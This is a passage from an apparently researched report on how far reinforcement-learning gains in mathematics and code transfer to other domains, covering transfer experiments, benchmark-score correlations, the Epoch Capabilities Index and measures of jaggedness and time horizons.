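Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, and *g<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>* are the gradients of the two losses, which set the direction of each domain's training steps. If the two directions roughly agree, the inner product ⟨*g<sub>i</sub>*, *g<sub>j</sub>*⟩ is positive and training in one domain improves performance in the other. Training in one domain has no effect on the other if the directions are at right angles, and makes performance there worse if they are opposite.

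Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, measured these directions while training small models on the six Guru domains, with a different set of science questions. The direction for tables was roughly the same as those for science, simulation and logic. The directions for mathematics and code pointed slightly away from almost all the others, including each other. All of these relationships were weak, but accuracy scores followed a similar pattern. Training on 1,000 table problems raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 points for 1,000 mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues think pretraining had already included so much mathematics and code that more practice only improved skills the models already had.

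This agrees with the supplier who told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks do less to improve a model's other abilities. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks mathematics as the best source of transfer among four domains, including database queries and general reasoning. Nine of the twelve pairs of domains showed a gain, and the largest, 25.9 points, was from mathematics to general reasoning. Training on database queries lowered the figure for mathematics by 4.0 points. These figures are changes in a mathematically guaranteed minimum accuracy, which can rise by more or less than the actual accuracy. The two papers also tested different targets. How much mathematics training helps may depend on what the model already knows and what it has to do next.

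In both experiments that used the Guru domains, models trained on an even mixture did about as well in each domain as models trained on that domain alone, and often better. This suggests that a developer can add a domain without noticeably harming performance in the others, at least when there are only six. It doesn't show that mixed training beats specialised training for the same amount of training, because the mixtures contained about six times as many problems in total.

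Cheng and colleagues also trained a 7B model on all 92,000 Guru problems. It scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, against 1.0% and 0.6% for two models that other groups had trained from the same base with a focus on mathematics. The 7B model's advantage mostly disappeared on tests outside Guru's six domains. It scored 18.6% on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks, while the best rival scored 19.8%. The 32B version led on LiveBench, with 34.3% against 28.8%.

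### Training without an answer key

All of these experiments relied on checkable answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning also works without them, and whether those gains transfer. Earlier comparisons had usually changed the subject of the training prompts and the kind of reward together. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same training algorithm and 5,000 prompts.

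The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in technical subjects), or ordinary chat requests with no reference answer. The reward came from either a checker or a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. Yin and colleagues measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model compares the trained model's responses with another model's. The table gives scores in per cent.

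| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
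| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

For mathematics and code, neither choice mattered much. The model trained on chat, without seeing any correct answers, did almost as well on MATH-500 as the one trained on mathematics with a checker. On AIME, which has harder problems, it scored 11.7% against 14.3%. Reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, so the improvement wasn't just tidier formatting. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning as part of what people prefer.

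For conversation, the choice of prompts and the choice between a checker and a reward model both mattered. On mathematics prompts, switching from the checker to the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, because correct solutions to a competition problem are much alike. On web questions, where explanations vary more in quality, the same switch added 12.7 points. With a checker, changing the prompts hardly helped. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group had trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. This is a small example of the early plateau that Ord proposed for skills that are hard to check.

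Combining the subjects cost very little. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat and kept the reward model, the score on MATH-500 went from 78.8% to 78.6%. The mixture also achieved 95% of the Arena-Hard gain from chat alone, and 87% of the AlpacaEval gain. This makes sense given how quickly the different skills improve. With only 1,000 chat prompts, a model already scored 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, close to its results with 5,000. Its AlpacaEval score went on climbing, from 34.8% with 1,000 prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000. Half the prompts were therefore enough for most of the mathematics gain, which left the other half free to improve conversation. (The runs with more prompts also had more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the two.)

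Using the checker for the mathematics half of the mixture raised MATH-500 to 81.0% but lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0% to 46.5%. Yin and colleagues also tried training in two stages. Training on mathematics with a checker and then on chat gave the best MATH-500 score of any of their 4B models, 83.2%, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3%. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2% to 52.2%. The general pattern held in an 8B model.

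Training a base model on mathematics with a checker produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that chat training did, and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. That is a lot of transfer to a very different kind of task. But base models barely behave like assistants, so some of the gain probably came from learning to answer requests at all.

Scores from a language-model judge also call for some caution, because the judge and the reward model may favor the same kinds of answers. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. It stayed ahead of the models trained with a checker, but by 11 to 13 points instead of 26 to 31. Its lead on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting.

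The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve everyday conversation without an answer key. It is much weaker evidence that it can improve legal memos or research plans, where a pleasing answer can be badly wrong and only an expert may notice. A general reward model also gives one overall score instead of grading against a rubric written for the task.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

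Transfer looks weaker when models have to act over many steps. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments (an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world) and tested them in all five. The 7B models gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer was about 8% of the direct gain for the 7B models and about 7% for the 3B models.

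These averages are small, but some of the individual effects were large. Training with the search engine raised the 7B model's score in the shop from 28.6% to 47.1%, and training in the grid world lowered it to 10.3%. Skills carried over very well within a single environment. A model trained only on easy shopping tasks improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones. Much of what the models learn seems to be how a particular environment works, which is of little use in an environment with different rules.

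In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' scores in unseen environments fell as training continued. The agents, based on Llama-3.1-8B, trained in a simulated shop, household or science laboratory, or on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Surface similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. Training on Sokoban prepared agents for the laboratory better than training in the household did, even though household and laboratory tasks involve similar actions. Transfer was better from environments that gave agents more to read at each step and required more planning.

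That pattern could easily be a coincidence with only four environments, so Liu and colleagues tested part of it. They added small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent saw, without changing the task, and transfer improved. Having the agent reason step by step also helped preserve its abilities elsewhere. Transfer therefore depends partly on how a developer builds its environments.

The improvement also depends on the number of training environments. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing that number from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, and the score on a web-search test from 7.0% to 47.0%. Most of the improvement came within the first 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, with models of 1.7B to 8B parameters improving as the number of environments rose towards 85.

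Varied training problems can even improve performance in other subjects. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds, all involving code, improved more in mathematics than a copy trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests.

A model trained in more environments may score better on a test because it has practised something similar, rather than because it has become a better general learner. With 2,000 environments, at least one is likely to resemble the test. This is a small-scale version of Newman's "insane number of things in distribution". Such practice may not help much with work that nobody has simulated.

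### Transfer by source and target

The next table lists results for particular pairs of domains. Arrows show scores before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Starting model | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Code | Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.7% → 40.6% | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code | Qwen3-4B-Base | 58.5% → 82.9% | Yin and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Code | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Almost flat | Tan and colleagues |
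| Mathematics | Science | Qwen3-14B-Base | 42.6% → 57.7% | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Science | Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.4% → 43.4% | Yin and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5, larger sizes | Decline, clearest at 14B | Tan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Medicine, law, finance | 1.5B model distilled from R1 | Decline | Hu and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Simulation | Small model, at most 3B | +5.0 points | Yang and colleagues |
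| Mathematics | Chat | Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3% → 29.9% | Yin and colleagues |
| Code | Medicine, law, finance | 1.5B model distilled from R1 | Decline | Hu and colleagues |
| Tables | Simulation | Small model, at most 3B | +14.6 points | Yang and colleagues |
| Tables | Logic puzzles | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Little gain | Cheng and colleagues |
| Chat | Mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6% → 79.2% | Yin and colleagues |
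| Chat | Code | Qwen3-4B-Base | 58.5% → 82.3% | Yin and colleagues |
| Online shop | Four other environments | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.8 points on average | Xi and colleagues |
| Grid world | Four other environments | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.2 points on average | Xi and colleagues |

When models are trained in another domain, code is the subject that improves most often, and it is also one of the most common subjects in pretraining data. The evidence for law, medicine and finance is discouraging, but it comes mainly from one study with some doubtful test scores. These three fields matter most for judging whether a trend in mathematics and code holds for the wider economy.

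### Do small-model results hold at the frontier?

The largest developers train much bigger models than the ones in these experiments, so the results would underestimate transfer in those models if transfer grew with size. There is little sign that it does. Cheng and colleagues found very similar patterns at 7B and 32B parameters, and Tan and colleagues saw no improvement in transfer up to 72B. When Hu and colleagues compared different sizes of the same model, the larger ones gained more inside the trained domain than outside it. However, *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that small models benefited less from reinforcement learning in simulated environments, and suggests that they explore less effectively and so learn strategies that work poorly elsewhere.

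These experiments used far less computing power than Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam, which took some 7 million chip-hours by Lambert's figures. Cheng and colleagues trained their 7B Guru model on 160 chips for about three days, or roughly 11,500 chip-hours. Reflection used about 600 times as much, on faster chips. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs took under 30 chip-hours. More training doesn't necessarily bring more transfer, though. As training went on, Hu and colleagues found that the gap between domains widened, and Liu and colleagues found that performance outside the trained domain fell.

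A frontier model also begins a new round of training already able to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools. If most of the general benefit comes from the first reinforcement learning a base model receives, then Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both measured transfer at its strongest, and another month of mathematics training would improve a frontier model's other abilities less. No experiment here follows one model through enough rounds of training to confirm this.

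Apparent transfer could also come from overlap between pretraining data and tests. Public benchmarks such as MATH-500 and HumanEval have been online for years, so a base model may have seen some of the questions with their answers. Training on any subject could then help the model produce answers it has partly memorized. Frontier models have probably seen even more of this material. New, private tests in each domain would avoid the problem.

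The best argument for stronger transfer at the frontier is that models there train in more varied environments. Most of these experiments used between one and six training domains, and the largest used about 2,000 environments, whereas Lambert estimates about a million for reinforcement learning of agents. Theory suggests that such variety should favour strategies that work almost everywhere, and the rise in scores with more environments fits that prediction. But the returns in *Agent-World* were already shrinking between 500 and 2,000 environments, and all four of its tests involved using tools, much like the training. Its results therefore don't show how a model trained in a million environments would handle work unlike any of them.

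## Statistics of existing scores: do benchmark scores rise together?

Outsiders can't run transfer experiments on the newest commercial models, but they have thousands of those models' benchmark scores. The scores rise together so closely that one number per model predicts most of them. General AI progress could explain this, but so could other causes. Abilities can also rise together at different rates, so a trend line through mathematics and coding scores may not show how fast other abilities are improving.

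### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%, so the scores reveal little about differences within either group. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale, which Epoch AI now uses for the ECI. They assume that each model *m* has a single capability *C<sub>m</sub>*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *α<sub>b</sub>*. The expected score is

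$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. It is shallower when the questions vary more in difficulty.

GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, has an ECI of about 142. Epoch AI lists its scores as 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Suppose that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Turning the formula round, a score of 78% puts the model ln(0.78/0.22)/0.1 ≈ 12.7 points above the mock AIME's difficulty, which must therefore be about 129.3. A score of 19% puts it 14.5 points below FrontierMath's difficulty, which must be about 156.5. For GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, the formula then predicts

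$$\sigma(0.1 \times (150 - 129.3)) \approx 89\%, \qquad \sigma(0.1 \times (150 - 156.5)) \approx 34\%$$

The same eight points of capability add 11 percentage points on the easier test and 15 on the harder one.

The slope of 0.1 was a guess, and it isn't quite right. With that slope, the formula predicts a FrontierMath score of about 15% for GPT-5 nano, which has an ECI of 138.8, but the model scored 8%. The fitting program adjusts every slope, difficulty and capability together to minimize the squared errors across the whole table, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared, as long as other models link them.

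The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add ten to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention.

One number per model fits the data well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. However, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things.

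### One large component

A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15, according to its notes on the method) and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts how models will rank in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test does.

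Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of all the benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. In Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, the first component accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even across very different tests: 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.27 for a set of games, 0.24 for computer-aided design and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

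Several analyses from 2026 found an even larger first component. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the same leaderboard operator. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models from several years. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and analysed the parts of the resulting table with no missing scores.

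| Analysis | Data | Largest component's share |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham, Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 or later, models with at least 8 scores, gaps filled with estimates | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 models, 7 benchmarks | 78% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 models, 4 benchmarks | 90% |
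| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

These shares depend heavily on which tests are included. They are smallest for Burnham's collection, which covers vision and computer use as well as the usual mathematics and code, and largest for a small set of well-known text benchmarks.

Predicting hidden scores is a harder test than describing known ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. Their predictions were best when they summarized each model with two numbers, and using more made them worse. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the actual score. For 27 newly released models, they used only five of each model's scores and data from before its release, and the median error was 4.8 points. Some errors were large, which a median doesn't show. The pattern also appears outside exam-style scores. *LLM Evaluation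 as Tensor Completion* (2026) rates models from head-to-head comparisons, and three components account for about 95% of its table of model strengths by type of task.

### The smaller components

Burnham's second component is only borderline significant. It gives high positive weights to agentic tests, such as office work in a simulated company and operating a computer, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest level of FrontierMath. A colleague who saw the weights said "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models. GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham counts this as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, in which developers must work on each ability separately.

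Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second component with Claude models at one end and competition mathematics at the other. But in their data, coding and long-document tasks fell at the Claude end, and agentic web search fell at the mathematics end. They cite earlier work that relates this component to how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark contains. The smaller components change depending on which benchmarks are included, so it would be unwise to treat any of them as a fixed ability.

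If targeted post-training is making models more specialised, the first component's share should shrink over time. Krakauer reports that on four older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, it fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. However, Krakauer acknowledges that the later group contains only four models, too few for a reliable estimate. The best models were also close to the maximum on these tests by then, so small differences and errors in the questions could have scrambled their order. Zhu's much larger snapshot from 2026 still has one dominant component.

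Zhu also looked for a separate ability behind paid work. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate such work, including GDPval (a set of professional tasks) and a test of customer service in banking. These four didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in a held-out work benchmark, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The three factors helped about as much with the eight academic and technical benchmarks, so the improvement isn't evidence of a distinct economic skill. The improvement also disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data less well.

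This gives fair support for using a general index to forecast performance on work benchmarks. But Zhu held out one benchmark at a time, so each prediction also used scores from the other three work benchmarks. All four are also well-known tests that developers have strong reasons to train for.

A Bayesian extension of the ECI, from late summer 2026, gives each model four abilities instead of one. Leaving aside an allowance for guessing, its formula is

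$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_{bk}\,C_{mk} - D_b\Big)$$

where *α<sub>bk</sub>* is how much benchmark *b* depends on ability *k*. The extension includes human test-takers, and they are the best reason for wanting more than one ability. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale can't produce both orders. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The best models come out above every group of humans in scientific knowledge but below human experts on the puzzles.

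Four abilities predict held-out scores much better than one, but the data are too sparse to establish which four. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and repeated runs of the fitting program produced different sets of abilities until its designers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. When the designers tried a version in which a task requires all its abilities at once, as many jobs do, the program did not converge on an answer.

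### Why scores could rise together without transfer

Scores on different benchmarks can rise together because of the models' release dates, much as foot size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the later model would score higher on nearly any test.

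Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. This reduced the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the fall is wide, from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so time may explain a lot of the agreement or almost none. The adjustment also removes any real increase in general ability, because release date stands for everything that improves from year to year.

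Model size is another common cause of benchmark scores rising together. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examines whether benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that they measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. Psychologists test for this with factor models, which explain many scores by a few hidden abilities. When Kearns applied a factor model to a large leaderboard of openly available models, the dominant factor largely reflected the number of weights. According to Zhu's summary, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities produce the scores, with some measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than methods that use size and scores alone.

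A correlation due to model size may still reflect real generality. Larger models learn more from pretraining, which covers nearly every subject, so they could well improve at nearly everything. But a correlation produced by pretraining doesn't show that a model will improve at everything when its developer instead uses the computing power for reinforcement learning in mathematics and code. Most of the historical data come from a period when pretraining accounted for more of the progress than it does now.

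Developers could also produce the correlation deliberately. Suppose a developer trains each new model separately in mathematics and law, and neither kind of training helps with the other subject. Its four yearly models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and 30, 45, 55 and 75 in law. The rank correlation is still 1. Comparing only models of the same age wouldn't solve the problem, because richer developers can buy more training data for both subjects.

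*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme statistical models. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the others. In the other, a single ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. The correlations between benchmark scores clearly rule out the first, but they are compatible with the contingent world, because abilities that developers must train separately can still be correlated across AI models if developers train them all.

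The choice of benchmarks adds to the difficulty. Ho and colleagues say their collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, but developers know about widely used benchmarks and may train for them. Epoch AI accepts that this could lead the index to overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more. Many occupations have almost no test questions, so they have no scores to correlate.

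### Testing skills that nobody trained

Burnham proposes testing models on an unusual benchmark they haven't seen, which would show whether developers' separate efforts explain the correlations. The test would work best on models released within a few months of each other, because release date could otherwise produce the same result.

Burnham's data already include some odd tests, such as SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. SimpleBench has a weight of 0.27 in the first component, almost the same as the mock AIME's 0.28. But it is well known, so developers may have trained their models on similar questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the high correlations among standard benchmarks as a limitation and introduces NeuroCognition, a set of more basic cognitive tests, as a contrast.

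Epoch AI has since come closer to the test that Burnham described. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that developers are unlikely to have used in post-training. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These results are evidence against the most extreme version of the contingent world, in which untrained skills do not improve.

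These results don't show how far the improvement extends. Someone who has learned Python has learned most of what a rarer programming language requires, and a puzzle with a definite solution resembles the tasks that developers use in RLVR. In another Epoch AI test, models that repeatedly played a long, strategic board game were fairly good from the start but improved little or not at all with practice. Burnham still considers the cause of the correlations an open question, and is least certain about skills that are hard to check.

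### Rising together is not rising equally fast

Even perfect transfer tests would leave a gap between correlation and the error that matters for forecasts. Suppose that models' ability in law is always τ times their general capability, so that with τ = 0.2 they gain one point in law for every five points elsewhere. A law benchmark with slope *a* and difficulty *d* would then have expected scores of

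$$\sigma\big(a(\tau C_m - d)\big) = \sigma\big(a\tau\,(C_m - d/\tau)\big)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the ECI model. The fitting program would therefore fit the benchmark perfectly, with a slope of *aτ* and a difficulty of *d*/τ. The rank correlation with every other benchmark would be 1, and there would be only one component, even though progress in law would be five times slower.

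An unusually shallow slope isn't enough to reveal this, because a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions also has a shallow slope, and we can't tell the two apart from scores alone. The program would also miss a constant lag. If every model were ten points worse at law than at mathematics, the program would estimate that the law benchmark was ten points harder. Principal component analysis usually can't detect either pattern, because analysts first rescale each benchmark to the same average and spread.

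Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The separate indices are useful for comparing developers and for identifying a model that is unusually strong in mathematics for its general level. But because Epoch AI scales them to match the general index, they can't show whether models as a group are better at mathematics than at cybersecurity, or are improving faster in one field than the other.

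High correlations therefore show that the fields with benchmarks have improved over the same period, and that the same models tend to lead in most of them. The size of a forecaster's error depends on τ, and the correlations provide almost no information about it.

### A scale without equal intervals

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals like this. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but each extra mark in an exam generally isn't the same increase in ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test probably knows more than someone who gets 4, but isn't 50% better at mathematics.

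The intervals between ECI scores depend on the S-shaped curve used to calculate them, and another curve would give different intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-curve makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and the step from 50% to 88% worth two. Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve explained 86.4%. The choice of curve hardly affects the broad picture. Lewis found a correlation of 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks, so nearly any reasonable curve would produce a similar chart.

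Lewis is more worried about the benchmarks themselves, because people design them to distinguish between the models available at the time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, on the paper's original scale. Reasoning models and many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared that same year. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The new benchmarks may have shifted the meaning of "general capability" towards what the new models did best, in which case some of the acceleration came from a change in what the index measures.

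This would be an example of the central worry about trend lines: developers train for reasoning, benchmark makers test reasoning, and the index shows the gains as faster general progress. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks could have steeper slopes because most of the data come from recent models, which score near the maximum on very easy tests and near the minimum on very hard ones. The index may also have handled the change correctly and measured a real acceleration. WeirdML, whose tests didn't change in this way, showed no acceleration, but it is only one benchmark.

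The acceleration itself is also uncertain. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress never sped up, their method still detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. Refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score would help test Lewis's explanation. That explanation would look much stronger if the acceleration disappeared, but if it remained, new benchmarks couldn't be the whole cause.

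Readers who replied to Lewis mostly accepted the argument, and one wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. Another objected that even temperature is less simple than it looks, because the Kelvin scale doesn't measure difficulty. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Engineers work with imperfect scales by checking whether a measurement predicts an outcome they care about, such as the cost of heating a home. The same reader suggested asking narrower questions about AI, such as whether it can solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

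Lewis's argument also limits what τ can mean. Saying that law improves half as fast as mathematics requires a unit of progress that is the same size in both fields, and benchmark scores don't provide one. The factors by which an index overstates progress, such as 2.3 or 1.16, make sense only after someone chooses such a unit.

Measuring gaps in time avoids this problem. If one developer's models reach 60% on a benchmark nine months after another's, the gap is nine months regardless of the curve that relates scores to capability. To compare two fields this way, researchers need a level of performance that means the same thing in both, and they usually use that of a skilled human.

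## Comparisons across domains: how uneven are current models, and is the gap closing?

Researchers can compare a model's abilities in different fields by measuring how far above or below people it scores on each test, or by finding how long a task must take a person before the model tends to fail at it. By either measure, the models of 2025 were very uneven. Many of their best-known weaknesses have since shrunk or disappeared, but it is harder to tell whether the models became more general or developers trained them on the weaknesses that critics had pointed out.

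### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness. For each task *i*, they take the model's score *x<sub>i</sub>*, subtract the average human score μ<sub>i</sub> and divide by the standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>, which measures how much people's scores vary. They then limit the result to between −*C* and *C*:

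$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The limit, for example *C* = 3, keeps one vastly superhuman skill from swamping the rest. A chart of these values across many tasks is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index *J* is their standard deviation,

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄′* is the average of the values. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything has a *J* of 0, and so does one that is equally worse at everything.

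For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its value is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives −1.02. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two values, or 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks, but much more at the puzzles. Its values were 2.29 and 0.47, so *J* fell to 0.91.

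A falling *J* is good evidence that newer models are more even in ability only while models can still score higher on the tests. A perfect AIME score is worth 2.50 on this scale and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score 1.57, so every model with perfect scores on both gets a *J* of about 0.47, however much better it is at mathematics than at puzzles. The best models are already near the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98.5% for that model.

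The calculation also needs a human average and standard deviation for every task, ideally from the same kind of people. Morris and colleagues suggest using either a representative sample of adults or experts. Their own example mixes the two, comparing the model with expert competitors in mathematics and with a more general group on the puzzles. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics value would probably reach the limit of 3, raising *J* from 1.50 to 2.01.

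The choice of tasks matters just as much. A list of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning might have ten to twenty entries, while one European list of practical skills has about 14,000. *J* gives each entry equal weight, so splitting mathematics into five entries would change its value. Morris and colleagues left measuring real models across a full list to later work. They suggest calculating *J* at different stages of training, which could show whether RLVR makes a model more uneven.

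### Time horizons in different fields

A scale based on time can still measure progress after a model overtakes people on one exam, as long as researchers can keep finding longer tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the evaluation group METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and separate data on Tesla's self-driving software. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model works by looking at a screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter.

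But they were growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so with a doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. A forecaster can correct for this lag by adding two years. Self-driving improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Over two years, a skill that doubles every four months improves 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months improves about 2.3-fold. If a forecaster applied the software trend to driving, the error would grow every year.

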